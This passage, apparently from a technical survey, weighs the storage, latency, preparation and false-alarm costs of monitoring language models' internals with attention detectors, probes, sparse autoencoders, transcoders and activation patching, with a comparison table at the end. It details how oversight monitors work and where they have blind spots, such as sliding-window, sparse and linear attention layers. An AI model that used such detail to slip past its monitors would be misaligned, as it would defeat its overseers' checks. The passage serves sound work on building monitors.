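- It can add up the share of attention on the prompt, which Lookback Lens uses, during the normal pass.
- It can look up weights at a few positions chosen in advance shortly afterwards.
- To find how much attention a token receives from all later tokens, it has to compute every score a second time, because it needs each query's final sum first. Receiver-head scores would fall into this group.
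- Some graph methods still need the whole table.

They computed the measures behind five published detectors, including some that need the second pass, for every head and layer of Qwen3-8B. This added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The percentage falls partly because some of the overhead is fixed, and partly because they measured attention only from the tokens of the answer, which are a small part of a long input. The overhead would be larger for a long chain of reasoning. Their code processes a finished answer all at once, so it can't yet monitor a model while it generates text.

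In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) record attention weights during generation and keep only those above a threshold. Each row of weights sums to one, so at most ten weights in a row can reach 0.1, however long the text is. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000 tokens of input, this reduced tokens processed per second by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% when they recomputed the scores separately. A threshold suits heads that put 0.95 of their attention on one word, but it would work poorly for the fallback heads in the tree-search model because they spread their attention over many edges.

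For smaller jobs, simply saving the attention weights may be good enough. *VisConf* (2026) replayed stored answers through a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, once with FlashAttention-2 and once with ordinary attention that saved its weights. The version that saved weights took 0.99 to 1.18 times as long as FlashAttention-2, and the ratio was highest for the largest batches of answers.

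A second pass over the attention scores has to compute all the exponentials again, which may make it relatively slower on newer hardware. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips speed up matrix multiplication more than exponentials, so exponentials now limit the speed of attention. FlashAttention-4 works around this by approximating exponentials with other operations.

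### Models with fewer weights, or none

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the last w tokens, so the layer has about H × n × w attention weights. The ratio of attention weights to activations is then Hw/d, regardless of the text's length. With the same 32 heads and width of 5,000, a window of 1,024 tokens gives a ratio of 6.6 instead of 320, and a window of 128 gives 0.8.

Sliding-window layers are common in recent open models. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) has five of them, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for every layer with full attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. Companies generally don't publish these details for the strongest closed models. Volodichev and colleagues' code skips sliding-window layers, so it would miss most of Gemma 3's layers. At least one of the two layers containing Gemma 3 27B's rhyme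 heads must use a sliding window, but the window hardly matters for a couplet, where the last word is two tokens before the line break.

Only heads with full attention can directly read a plan stored thousands of tokens earlier, which leaves fewer heads to search. But information can also travel in stages, with one layer copying it part of the way and a later layer moving it further. No single attention weight would then link the plan to the place where the model uses it.

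Sparse attention also reduces the number of attention weights. In DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), a small extra module scores all earlier tokens and selects 2,048 for each query, and the attention heads use only those. A monitor could record which tokens the module selects, but it would need the module's scores to measure how close an unselected token came to being selected.

Linear attention has no attention pattern in the usual sense. The layer adds each token's key and value to a fixed-size matrix and uses the query to read from it, rather than comparing the query with every earlier key. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) does this in three of every four layers. One can still calculate how much each earlier token contributed, but this requires old keys that the model doesn't keep. The contributions can also be negative and needn't sum to one. The layers still write to a residual stream, so a probe works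 as before. A developer who expects to change the attention design therefore has a reason to prefer activation monitors.

### Running a monitor on live traffic

Using a second language model of similar size to check every conversation could double the cost of serving the first. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, because Gemini has already computed the activations they use. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the inference cost.

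Getting the activations out of the server can take longer than running the probe. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software for doing this and gives the delay per token as roughly:

number of vectors read × (time to copy one vector + time to run the probe on it)

The delay a probe adds depends on whether the server waits for its result before generating the next token, not directly on the size of the model. Waiting allows the probe to stop the answer, but servers usually process many users' requests together, so a slow probe on one request can delay the whole batch. A probe that runs alongside the model causes no delay but may detect a problem too late.

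Blum and colleagues measured nine tools, mostly probes and steering methods, on four models. On average, a tool reduced tokens processed per second by 1.84%, and a probe on a single layer was among the tools that slowed the model least. Popular research software is much slower. Steering one layer increased the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% in their system. A monitor that seems too slow in a research notebook may therefore be practical after some engineering.

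Sparse features take more time and memory to monitor because the dictionary is many times wider than the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%, and autoencoders on five layers by 13.5 to 42.8%. For Llama 3.1 70B, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, which left less room for stored keys and values. The server could handle about 35 requests at a time with the autoencoders loaded and about 50 after reclaiming their memory.

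### Learning what to look for

Training a probe takes little computing power if labelled examples exist. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples for the Gemini probes. McKenzie and colleagues trained each of their probes in at most two hours on one GPU, using saved activations. Storing those 414 GB of activations cost less than $10 a month, and computing for the whole project cost about $7,000. Long texts are harder to work with because one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up 9 GB at a width of 5,000.

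For a planning probe, the cost of labelling includes intervening on the model to find out which texts it planned.

Activation patching needs very few examples. Ma and Rui needed five pairs of prompts for patching, but 1,000 recorded runs to compute steering vectors for the same question, and then more prompts to test them. They estimate that patching needs one to two orders of magnitude less data. It still takes a fair amount of computing. With 20 completions per pair, testing two positions in each of Gemma3 27B's 62 layers means generating 12,400 second lines.

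An attention monitor for planning has the same patching costs, because someone has to find the planning site before choosing heads.

Transcoders take the most computation to prepare. Maar and colleagues, citing Ameisen and colleagues, say that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, even for a model of modest size. This is partly because the transcoders are so large. The smaller one that Jacopin used for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, and the model's residual stream has 2,304 entries. If every feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, the transcoder has about 14 billion weights, more than five times as many as the model.

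Using a finished transcoder takes much less compute than training one. Jacopin ran every experiment on a consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory. Hanna and Ameisen say their experiments on Qwen-3 need at least 40 GB of GPU memory and take about a day on a GPU with 140 GB, and they recommend 3 TB of disk space. They also point out that a probe must be retrained for each task, whereas one set of transcoders worked for articles, verbs and rhymes. Training transcoders could therefore be worthwhile for a team that wants to look for many kinds of plan, but few open transcoders exist for large models.

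### False alarms and model updates

Reviewers' time can easily cost more than the computing. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raised 10,094 alarms in a million conversations, of which 95 were correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 841 hours, or almost nine hours for every true case. Adding the example's second monitor would leave about 190 alarms and 16 hours of review, but would miss about five more true cases. The second monitor would check only the 1% of conversations that the first one flagged, so even a fairly expensive language model could be worth using.

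A reviewer might be able to judge in five minutes whether a short conversation is harmful, but establishing that the model was following a plan would take longer. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand a feature graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, reviewing the 190 alarms would take 570 hours.

Retraining the model may change the directions that a probe reads and the jobs that particular heads do. The developer can reuse the labelled texts, record new activations and retrain the probe within hours. Selected heads need a new round of patching, and transcoders may need days of training or more. The developer also has to choose new alarm thresholds, because the old scores may no longer mean the same thing.

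Volodichev and colleagues avoid retraining after each update by giving the finished answer to a small, unchanging second model and monitoring that model instead. This works for checking an answer against a document, even when the answer comes from a closed model. It can't reveal a plan that isn't written in the answer, because the second model receives only the text.

Changes in the serving software can also break a monitor. Khatri's software depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, a widely used serving program, so it accepts only one minor version and checks for it when it runs. In vLLM's code for Llama models, the obvious place to read the residual stream contains the MLP output instead. A probe connected there would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. One of Jacopin's corrections concerned a similar mistake.

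The table compares the main methods, using the same 32 heads, width of 5,000 and 100,000 tokens where storage depends on them.

| Method | Storage | Running cost | Preparation | What an alarm tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | One score per token, or 1 GB to keep the activations | About 2% or less | Labelled texts and a few GPU-hours for each property | The activations resemble those of the labelled examples |
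| A few known heads | A few weights per position checked | Well under 1% | Patching to find the position and heads, then a baseline | The model is attending to a certain place, but not what it copies |
| Attention summaries | 22.5 KiB per answer token in Qwen3-8B | 1.4 to 16% | Labelled answers | Attention is distributed in an unusual way |
| Full attention patterns | 320 GB per layer | About 20% in one test of recomputed scores | Labelled texts or a search for useful patterns | Which positions attend to which |
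| Sparse features | Several GB of GPU memory for the dictionary | 3 to 9% for one layer, up to 43% for five | Days on an H100 or more for each model | A concept is active, whether planned or only mentioned |
| Descriptions in words | A short text per vector | Hundreds of generated tokens per vector | Training two copies of the model | A possible plan in plain language, perhaps partly invented |
| Activation patching | Activations from a few runs | Extra runs for every check | A few prompt pairs for each kind of plan | The output depends on what the model stored at that position |
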